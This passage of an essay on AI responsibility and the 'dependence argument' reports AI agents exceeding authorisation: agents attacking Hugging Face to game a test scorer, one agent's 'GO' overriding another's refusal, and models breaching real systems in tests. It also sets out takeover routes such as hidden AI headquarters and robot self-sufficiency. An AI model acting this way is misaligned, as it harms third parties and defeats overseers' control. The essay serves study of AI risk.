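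The AI's act is a cause in every row, assuming the person would otherwise have left the valve alone. The person's blame varies from none to nearly all, because blame depends on what people knew and what pressure they were under. Neither affects how fast the water rises. Gardner makes the same point about coercion, which can reduce or remove a killer's guilt without changing the killer's contribution to the death.

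The plumber's case is the strongest one for saying that the AI didn't cause the harm, because his act was free, informed and deliberate. But Hart and Honoré's principle makes an exception for people acting together, and accepting money to carry out someone's plan is quite different from exploiting a ladder he happened to find. If a human landlord had made the same offer, we would say that the landlord had the cellar flooded.

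The neighbour's case is harder to judge. If the newts exist and the AI's arguments are honest, she has made up her own mind, much as she might after reading a leaflet. If the AI invented the newts, her case is like the ignorant caretaker's. Most real persuasion probably falls between the two, with true claims, exaggerations and a lot of flattery.

The tenant's legal position is worse than it appears in the table. English criminal courts accept duress as a full defence only when someone is threatened with death or serious injury, so a threat to publish letters would not excuse her. Most people would still think her less to blame than the plumber.

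The last column has little to do with blame. If the plumber refuses, he takes no part in the harm, though the cellar still floods once the AI finds another plumber. If he accepts, he can't excuse himself by saying that somebody else would have done it. Lawyers illustrate this problem with two hunters who independently shoot a man through the heart at the same moment. Both hunters plainly killed him, even though neither shot was necessary, since the other would have killed him. Hart and Honoré therefore counted an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Each shot passes this test, and so does the plumber's act, even though he was replaceable.

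The fourth exception applies to people who are not in the table. Suppose the company that runs the AI reads the AI's messages to the plumber, foresees the flood and does nothing. If the company had a duty to stop its system from damaging other people's property, the plumber's free choice would not excuse it for permitting the flood, in the sense of "permitting" used earlier.

### "A person chose it, so the AI did not do it"

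This inference has several possible meanings. If it means that a court can't convict the AI, the conclusion is true, but not because of the person's choice. A court couldn't convict the AI either if it had flooded the cellar through an electric valve with nobody involved.

If it means that the AI's act was not a cause, it is false in all five versions. Two people can each be fully a cause of the same flood. The claim assumes instead that responsibility for a harm is a fixed quantity, so any share the plumber bears reduces the AI's. Gardner notes that lawyers are tempted to think this way because the damages in a lawsuit are a fixed sum, which makes blaming someone else a good defence.

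The ignorant caretaker chose to close a valve without knowing that this would flood a cellar. According to the dependence argument, an AI can do serious harm only if people choose to take part. The harm did depend on somebody like the caretaker taking part, but she never had a choice about the harm itself. The tenant did see the harm coming, and she went ahead because the alternative looked worse to her.

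When an informed adult freely does something harmful, they could have prevented the harm by refusing, and it is fair to hold them accountable for not doing so. But their responsibility doesn't show that the AI was harmless, or that the next person asked will refuse.

### Chail's chatbot

A real case shows how hard it can be to measure an AI's contribution. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, had long conversations with an artificial friend he had created on the app Replika. In the exchanges Krook quotes, Chail said he was an assassin and the chatbot replied, "I'm impressed." It called his aim of killing Queen Elizabeth II "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow.

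Krook reports that the sentencing judge found the chatbot's encouragement to be part of the reason for the crime. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* adds that the judge also noted that Chail had intended to kill before these conversations. The encouragement therefore seems to have contributed to the crime but may not have been necessary for it. Honoré observed that this is common when one person influences another, because people act for several reasons at once and often can't tell which one made the difference.

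Krook thinks a human friend who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. That seems right as far as the words go, but a court would also have needed proof that the friend meant to encourage a killing. The chatbot agreed with whatever Chail told it, and nothing in the exchanges Krook quotes suggests it had a plan of its own. The judge neither decided whether the chatbot was culpable nor focused on the company behind it.

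### What courts have decided about chatbots and suicide

Families in the United States have since brought many civil suits over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. By late October 2026, the main rulings had dealt with whether and where the suits could go ahead, and none had settled whether a chatbot caused a death.

In the first prominent case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product for those claims, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The parties settled before the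 court ruled on the merits.

In early 2026 a court in San Francisco grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to proceed together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, based on the motion that led to the order. Five of the eight involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This law suits the families because it makes the encouragement itself a wrong, even if the person who died made the final decision. They would still have to connect the encouragement to the death and explain whose deliberate act it was when a program produced the words.

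Later suits raise three of the four exceptions to Hart and Honoré's principle: capacity, ignorance and a duty to prevent. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes a suit about a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him to believe that death was freedom. They also allege that young minds are not equipped to handle it, which is an argument about capacity.

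Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after stopping her medication. In a wrongful death suit against OpenAI, her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for stopping and urged her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If they are right, she stopped deliberately but on bad information, and she did not choose to die. No court has tested these allegations yet, and OpenAI had not answered them in court when the article appeared.

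A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI, in different courts, and the company asked for the federal suit to be dismissed. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in a procedural ruling in April 2026, reasoning that whether the chatbot caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his. The same conversations are at issue in both deaths, but Soelberg made choices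 that led to them and his mother did not.

### Krook's criminal mastermind

The chatbots in these suits could only talk. Krook considers AI agents that can also hire people, as some already do through RentAHuman. He imagines an agent that splits a crime into legal errands, such as renting storage space and buying tickets, and gives each to a different worker. Each worker would be an innocent agent, and a court would have no guilty planner to convict.

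He asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker would be criminally liable in each of five scenarios, mainly under English law. In the first, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. In the second, a user deliberately gets past an agent's safety limits to rob a bank. In the third, nobody can identify the user. In the fourth, several users give instructions without a clear chain of command. In the fifth, agents recruit other agents, which then recruit people.

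| Scenario | User | AI | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Many agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

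By Krook's count, liability is clear in one of twenty combinations, depends on somebody's knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and is absent in nine. These totals are correct only if the two developers marked "unlikely" are counted among the ten and the one marked "very unlikely" among the nine.

The count of nine overstates the problem. Five of the nine are the AI itself, which the law would not convict, and another is the unknown user, who may be guilty but hard to find. It is more useful to ask whether everyone in a row could escape liability at once. That can't happen with the criminal user, but it can with the misaligned agent if the workers know nothing, and with many agents if the user meant no crime. The real gap in liability is in these two rows, where nobody wanted the harm.

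Krook proposes making users and hired workers strictly liable, without proof of fault, for risks that have become common knowledge. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI's safety limits. He would hold developers strictly liable for dangers to society as a whole, and let courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian courts can. He also considers treating a user like the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is responsible under English law if it escapes and hurts someone.

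He rejects punishing the AI itself. If a court banned one copy, a user could carry on in a new chat. Banning the whole model would punish every copy that had done nothing wrong.

Strict liability for hired workers is the least attractive of these ideas, because it could convict the ignorant caretaker, whom the doctrine of innocent agency exists to protect. Krook also suggests a milder duty to make reasonable checks before obeying an AI's suspicious instructions. Under that duty, the careless caretaker would be liable instead, and more people might ask what a job is for, which they have to do before they can refuse it. Krook acknowledges a drawback to the offence of bypassing safety limits, which is that researchers also bypass them to find faults.

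### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in 2004. Manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products. Matthias argued that a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer could not foresee or control, so blaming the manufacturer would be unfair. Society would then have to choose between banning such machines and accepting harms for which nobody is responsible.

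There is still a good case for holding people responsible. People decide to build and release these systems and, unlike software, can respond to fines and prison. Officially accepting "the AI did it" as an excuse would also make it easier for companies to avoid blame, a concern close to Margaryan's worry about calling AI an agent at all.

The law can also hold someone responsible for a harm without pretending that anyone intended it. Honoré stressed that a person can be legally responsible for a harm without having caused it. Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit, and dog owners pay for bites, because the law assigns them the risk whether or not they did anything wrong. Legislators could assign the risk of AI agents to developers or users in the same way, and the owner of the cardboard boxes would then be compensated.

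Matthias's premise has also weakened since 2004. A developer may be unable to predict a particular crime, but courts generally ask whether that type of harm was foreseeable. After an incident like AISI's, anyone running a capable agent with open internet access would find it hard to claim that deception was unforeseeable.

Defenders of the gap can answer that paying for a harm differs from being to blame for it. A company that tested its agent carefully and still ends up with a pyramid scheme can compensate the victims, but it would be false to call its staff fraudsters. Blame might also fall on whoever is easiest to catch. Krook warns that when nobody can trace the user, the police will be under pressure to hold the hired worker responsible, as the only person they can find.

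This answer seems right about blame, which is the part of the gap that liability rules can't close. Insurance and strict liability can ensure that victims are paid. But if the AI deceived the caretaker, and its owner and developer had taken every reasonable precaution, a criminal court would not recognise anyone as having flooded the cellar on purpose, even though the flood was part of a plan.

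## Attacks on computer systems that no person carried out

The AI in the flooded cellar needed somebody to turn a valve by hand. If the valve had been electric and connected to a network, the AI could have closed it itself. Premise 1 of the dependence argument is that serious harm requires physical action, or long upkeep of the machines an AI runs on. Attacks on computers are the obvious test of this premise, because they can happen entirely over a network and end within days.

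Between September 2025 and July 2026, AI systems carried out most or all of the steps in several real attacks. The attacks differ in who chose the target, who planned the attack and who could have stopped it.

### A spying campaign with people in charge

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

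Human operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from studying a network to breaking into it, approve the use of stolen passwords, and decide what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

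The operators had to deceive Claude to get this far. They posed as employees of legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and gave Claude jobs that looked harmless individually. This reverses the roles in the ignorant caretaker's case, because here people hid the purpose of the work from the AI doing it.

GTG-1002 is a clear case of misuse. The attacks required the operators' approval because the operators had set them up that way, so the case doesn't show that human approval was necessary. But a person did have to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic could also see only the group's use of Claude, so people may have contributed more than it estimated.

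### The break-in at Hugging Face

Ten months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and no person approved any stage of the attack. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Most were copies of an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

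The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Many of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions.

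OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what happened next. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

The agents chose this target themselves. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without the attack.

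The agents also did the planning. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents took them on and delegated parts of them. Another told the group to wait while it prepared the next step, and at least some did. These agents were leaders in the sense defined earlier, though not very reliable ones. Agents sometimes ignored their peers' requests to pause, and they often got in one another's way.

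In the GTG-1002 campaign, a person gave permission at the important moments, but at Hugging Face another agent sometimes gave it. One agent stopped because it recognised that it should not harm real systems without authorisation. A second agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if somebody with authority had approved.

Some agents refused. One described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90 per cent of them joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. The few refusals made little difference because hundreds of other agents could do the work. This fits Karnofsky's argument that AIs might get the cooperation they need from other AIs, although he had something much larger in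 mind.

The agents also considered asking a person for help. One suggested emailing a dataset's owner to request access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent rejected the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. Other agents did request access to private datasets on Hugging Face, and a few of the requests succeeded, so some owners may have helped without knowing whom they were helping. The break-in itself used a different route, but it relied on access keys that Hugging Face users had carelessly left exposed on the internet.

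### Who could have stopped it

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI reports that on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board, but the people leading the response did not know the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, after agents had turned to the company's internal systems, and the company needed another day to connect this with the attack,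 which Hugging Face had already made public.

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It thinks the monitors alone would have been enough to prevent the break-in, because they would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier.

The OpenAI staff on call in June knew that agents were communicating in ways nobody had intended, and they let the run continue. They could not have known about the attack on Hugging Face, which was still two weeks away. They therefore permitted a risky test, but nobody agreed to the break-in that followed from it.

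The attack ended partly through luck. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. METR thinks an external process probably killed them, but could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Anthropic's three breaches

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The six runs affected three organisations.

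In each test, the model had to find a flag hidden on another machine. The instructions told it that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. It did have access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the machines were online.

In the first incident, a made-up company in the exercise shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated company, found the real one and broke into it in four runs. It took passwords and gained access to several hundred rows of real data in a database. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

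The second attack was by Mythos 5, the model that later pressed a maintainer to approve its code in AISI's test. Here it needed no approval to publish a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used passwords from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct.

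Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account, but the first providers it tried required a phone number, a barrier meant to keep out automated users. It tried and failed to get money to pay for a number, then found a provider that did not require one.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

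Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular chose any of these victims. Mythos 5 did not choose the security company either, because it had no information that the company existed when it published the package. The model was acting strategically, but its package could affect anyone who installed it.

Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. Neither the victims nor the people running the tests knew about the incidents in time to stop them.

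| Case | Who chose the target | Who planned | Who carried out the steps | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | People set the strategy and Claude worked out the tactics | Mostly Claude | The operators at each approval, and Anthropic once it noticed |
| Hugging Face | The agents | The agents | The agents | OpenAI, if it had understood the early warnings, and Hugging Face once it detected them |
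| Anthropic's three breaches | The models, or chance | The models | The models | Anthropic and Irregular, but neither knew that the tests were online |

### No accomplice, but plenty of people

On one reading, AI agents carried out the Hugging Face attack alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as driven "end to end" by a system of AI agents, and OpenAI writes of dangerous actions "that no human directed". In its technical report, OpenAI advises other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks require continuous human direction. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

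The other reading emphasises the part people played, and treats the incident as more like an industrial accident than a rebellion. OpenAI's staff built the model, gave it unsolvable tasks, and ran it on a network with security holes. During training they had also accidentally rewarded it for cheating, because some of its tricks earned high marks before anyone noticed them. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

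The best evidence for the second reading comes from an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. It put a model through ExploitGym with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers normally get, and measured how often the model tried to compromise the surrounding systems. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that people's choices about a model's setup greatly affect how often it attempts such attacks.

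Both readings are right, because they concern different kinds of participation. People built, maintained and partly directed these systems, but nobody carried out the attacks or knowingly permitted them. The accident reading is useful for deciding who should pay and what to fix. It does not support the dependence argument, because OpenAI's engineers could not withdraw from an attack they did not know about.

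The two companies' cases also differ in how far the models strayed from their instructions. ExploitGym's instructions limited OpenAI's agents to the specified weakness, and many of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so this was misalignment. Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure, since it had told its models to attack a target and had misinformed them about where they were. Anthropic is judging its own product, but its description seems fair for the research model that stopped. It fits Opus 4.7 least well, because in two of its four runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which looks more like an excuse than an honest mistake.

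The hundredfold reduction offers limited reassurance, because the measurement is preliminary and OpenAI's own. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 show that rare behaviour will turn up if people run enough tests. Safeguards also work only where somebody installs them, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. An attack of this kind would then require only one careless operator, even if all the others were careful.

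The evidence has weaknesses. METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent records to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they admit they could not rule out deception by it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The central claim that no person ran the attack is still fairly secure, because it was embarrassing for OpenAI to admit and Hugging Face had reached much the same conclusion before it knew whose agents they were.

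These incidents are also better evidence in one respect than tests on simulated networks, which evaluators usually use to measure hacking ability. A simulated network often has nobody defending it, and an attacker loses nothing by triggering alerts. The agents got into Hugging Face despite its working defences. Its staff responded, and it used its own AI systems to detect and analyse the intrusion.

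### How much damage they did

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that handle the platform's datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small component to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, the agents copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and data that the public uses. OpenAI had to rebuild some of its own systems and delay research, but reports no effect on its customers.

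This is a serious security breach for a company, but nobody was hurt, and it is far less serious than a takeover or a mass-casualty attack. Premise 1 is false if "serious harm" includes large thefts of data, because these agents took no physical action and needed their computers for only a few days. The premise could still be true of worse harms.

The damage was limited partly because the agents were trying to raise their test scores, and deleting or corrupting Hugging Face's data would not have helped. Nobody knows whether they would have done something more harmful if it had raised their scores, and METR's investigation did not cover that question. A more ambitious aim can add to the damage. GTG-1002's operators wanted intelligence from companies and governments, and they seem to have passed their access to other teams that could go on using it.

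To kill people, an attack like this would have to reach a system that lives depend on. This nearly happened without any AI in 2017, when a computer worm called WannaCry locked computers in British hospitals, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. The worm wasn't aimed at hospitals and needed no help from anyone there. But doctors could still treat many patients using paper records, and engineers at a power station or waterworks can often switch to manual controls. Pumps and switches already connected to a network could carry out the physical action that premise 1 requires, but an attacker who wanted deaths would have to take control of them and cause a failure faster than the staff could work around it, or hide the failure until it was too late to respond.

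An AI that can attack computer systems without human help may still be unable to keep itself running. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers. Once the company understood what was happening, it stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model. To survive such a shutdown, an AI would need a copy of itself on machines that its developer could not switch off. Anthropic reports that none of its models tried to escape its test environment or copy itself elsewhere. A copy that did get out would still depend on a building's electricity supply and maintenance crew. The crew might keep it going for months without knowing it was there, but they could switch it off if they found it.

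## Physical harm and survival without human labour

Premise 2 of the dependence argument is that an AI depends on people for physical action and upkeep. For example, an escaped AI would need a maintenance crew, which could switch it off. A physical action such as moving a weapon can take only an afternoon, while upkeep never ends and requires workers in many industries. An AI could therefore stop needing people for physical action long before it stops needing them for upkeep.

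### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined the most extreme physical harm, human extinction. Vermeer, who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, writes in Scientific American that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

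The team considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. People are so numerous and widely scattered that some would probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead.

The RAND team could not rule out an AI using pathogens to wipe out humanity. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves as the pandemic spread. To reach them, the AI would need human assistants or generally capable robots, while the people who maintained its machines were dying. The report predicts that "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

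People could survive a faster version of ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report treats this scenario as a possible counterexample to its hypothesis, though it describes an AI's contribution as unclear.

The team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it met four requirements:

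1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It controls the key physical systems, such as chemical plants.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and can hide what it is doing.
4. It can keep operating without human maintainers.

The first requirement is there because the team thinks none of its scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer still thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He would prefer to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research.

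The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the report doesn't explain why an AI much cleverer than its analysts would limit itself to the three technologies they chose. This is fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible, but it doesn't identify a fourth method or show that one exists.

The Observatory's better reply is that an AI already in control does not need to hurry. In RAND's pandemic scenario, survivors hide and the power fails because the killing happens quickly, while the AI does not yet run the world. An AI that had already taken over could have people build its robots first, and wait decades if necessary. This makes the fourth requirement much easier to meet, but the AI would have to keep control of those people the whole time. The Observatory assumes that humans who lost control would never regain it, which is a political claim that studies of pathogens or robots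 cannot settle.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that predicting extinction requires a separate argument from predicting severe harm. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the next. The paper treats permanent human disempowerment as a different outcome, which could happen even if people stayed alive and prosperous. RAND's doubts about extinction therefore offer little reassurance about a takeover, which its study did not set out to assess.

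### Karnofsky's answer to "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?"

In his 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those people, even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

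His argument relies on a very large number of AIs. Using figures based on an earlier report by Cotra, he assumes that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The same number of calculations used for training could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

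People could still unplug those computers. Karnofsky therefore expects hostile AIs to seek an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. A human ally could rent the property with money the AIs had earned, and the authorities might not notice anything odd because it would officially belong to a person. Alternatively, the AIs could stay on a company's servers and pretend to do their assigned work. AIs elsewhere would mostly behave until the headquarters was strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it.

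The claim about servers is easier to believe after the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents had been misusing their developer's systems for weeks before anyone understood what they were doing. The comparison with another planet is weaker, because people on another planet would presumably have their own power stations, while even hostile AIs would be running in our buildings and depending on us for electricity.

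Most of the ways AIs could get a headquarters also begin with people. People rent the building and install the servers, and a government may agree to protect the site. Karnofsky doesn't deny this. His argument doesn't refute premise 2, read literally, but it makes the premise much less comforting, because the AIs would need only some people, and those people might not know who they were working for.

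Time is another difficulty. Several hundred million AI researchers might design a new turbine very quickly, but somebody would still have to cast it, test it and connect it to a grid. A large building project is hard to hide, and the longer it took, the more likely people would be to notice, or other AIs with different aims to get in the way. Karnofsky replies that other AIs won't help us if they coordinate against us, but he asks readers to assume such coordination at the start of the essay. Rival governments, however, might build much of the headquarters themselves. A fortified AI laboratory with its own power supply would make sense as protection against a foreign attack, and it would also be hard for anyone to switch off from outside.

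Robots might let an AI act physically without human allies. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving hostile AIs. It nevertheless expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings and thinks that existing security practices could reduce the danger. An AI that hijacked a warehouse full of robots could use them without anyone's agreement, but it would need spare parts to keep them running.

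### Why ruling an empty world takes robots

The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes three outcomes. An AI could kill everyone without robots if it didn't mind destroying itself too. It could also rule the world without robots by forcing people to work for it. But ruling a world without people would require machines that could run and repair themselves.

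The best-known proposal for those machines is nanotechnology, in which an AI designs microscopic robots that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. According to the essay, the idea appeals to people who expect a sudden catastrophe because such robots might multiply within days, stay hidden until the AI was ready, and need no human workers. But many people doubt both that anyone could build them and that an AI could become clever enough to design them. A microscopic robot would also have room for very little computing, so the AI would still need ordinary data centres until its robots had built something better.

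The essay therefore offers a slower scenario without nanotechnology. In it, an AI takes over one country, governs it through a human puppet, and builds a robot economy there before attacking everyone else. The essay identifies chip factories as the main difficulty and includes a guess that the building work might take about a year.

This guess is hard to accept. The essay itself says that the robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy while staying secret enough to avoid an attack. It also says that concealment could be difficult and that other AIs might take over other countries in the meantime. The argument that an AI would need robots to outlive us is convincing, but the timetable isn't, and estimating a reasonable one requires a closer look at robots.

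### What self-sufficiency would take

Cotra counts AIs as self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, they would need robots to maintain the power supply, the data centres and one another. To multiply, they could first make their software more efficient, but they would eventually need more hardware. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build facilities to house them. Over time, they would also need to replace materials that ran out, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

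AIs might have all the necessary skills and still fail this test. If people were still running the power stations when they died, the AIs might not have enough robots in place to take over before the power failed. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between what AIs can do and what they are used for to last long. She thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

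Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In their debate, Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his forecast partly on having been too optimistic about robots before. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects that repairs, human helpers and thin profits all played a part.

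### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is their brains, while Lee worries more about their bodies, especially their hands, which have far fewer ways of sensing and moving than human hands do. A robot can learn to dance more easily than to pick something up without crushing it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so there is no good data for robots to learn from. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the possibility that a robot hand might use other sensors to make up for a poor sense of touch, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for not having human eyes. Lee also allows that if clumsy robots were cheap and reliable enough, people could adapt the world to them, for example by redesigning machines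 with bigger knobs.

The disagreement about the bottleneck matters because if robots are limited by the AI that controls them, a better AI could make every existing robot useful almost at once, but if they are limited by their hands, somebody has to build new robots. Cotra would like to know whether $100 million could buy a very good robot hand today, because that would show whether engineers don't know how to make one or can't make one profitably.

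Repair may be harder to solve than dexterity. Lee describes a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and breaks down within days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. He thinks robots made of steel and plastic might never match this, just as aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways but can't land on a branch.

Workers also have *tacit knowledge*, know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

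Cotra says companies will train AIs to do this work because it is profitable. She adds that AIs may also become good enough at learning to teach themselves the job, by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving through trial and error. The profit motive looks strong in chip making, where she expects demand to exceed what TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, can produce. Lee is less sure, because he suspects the factories have already automated most of their routine work and that people are there mainly to fix things.

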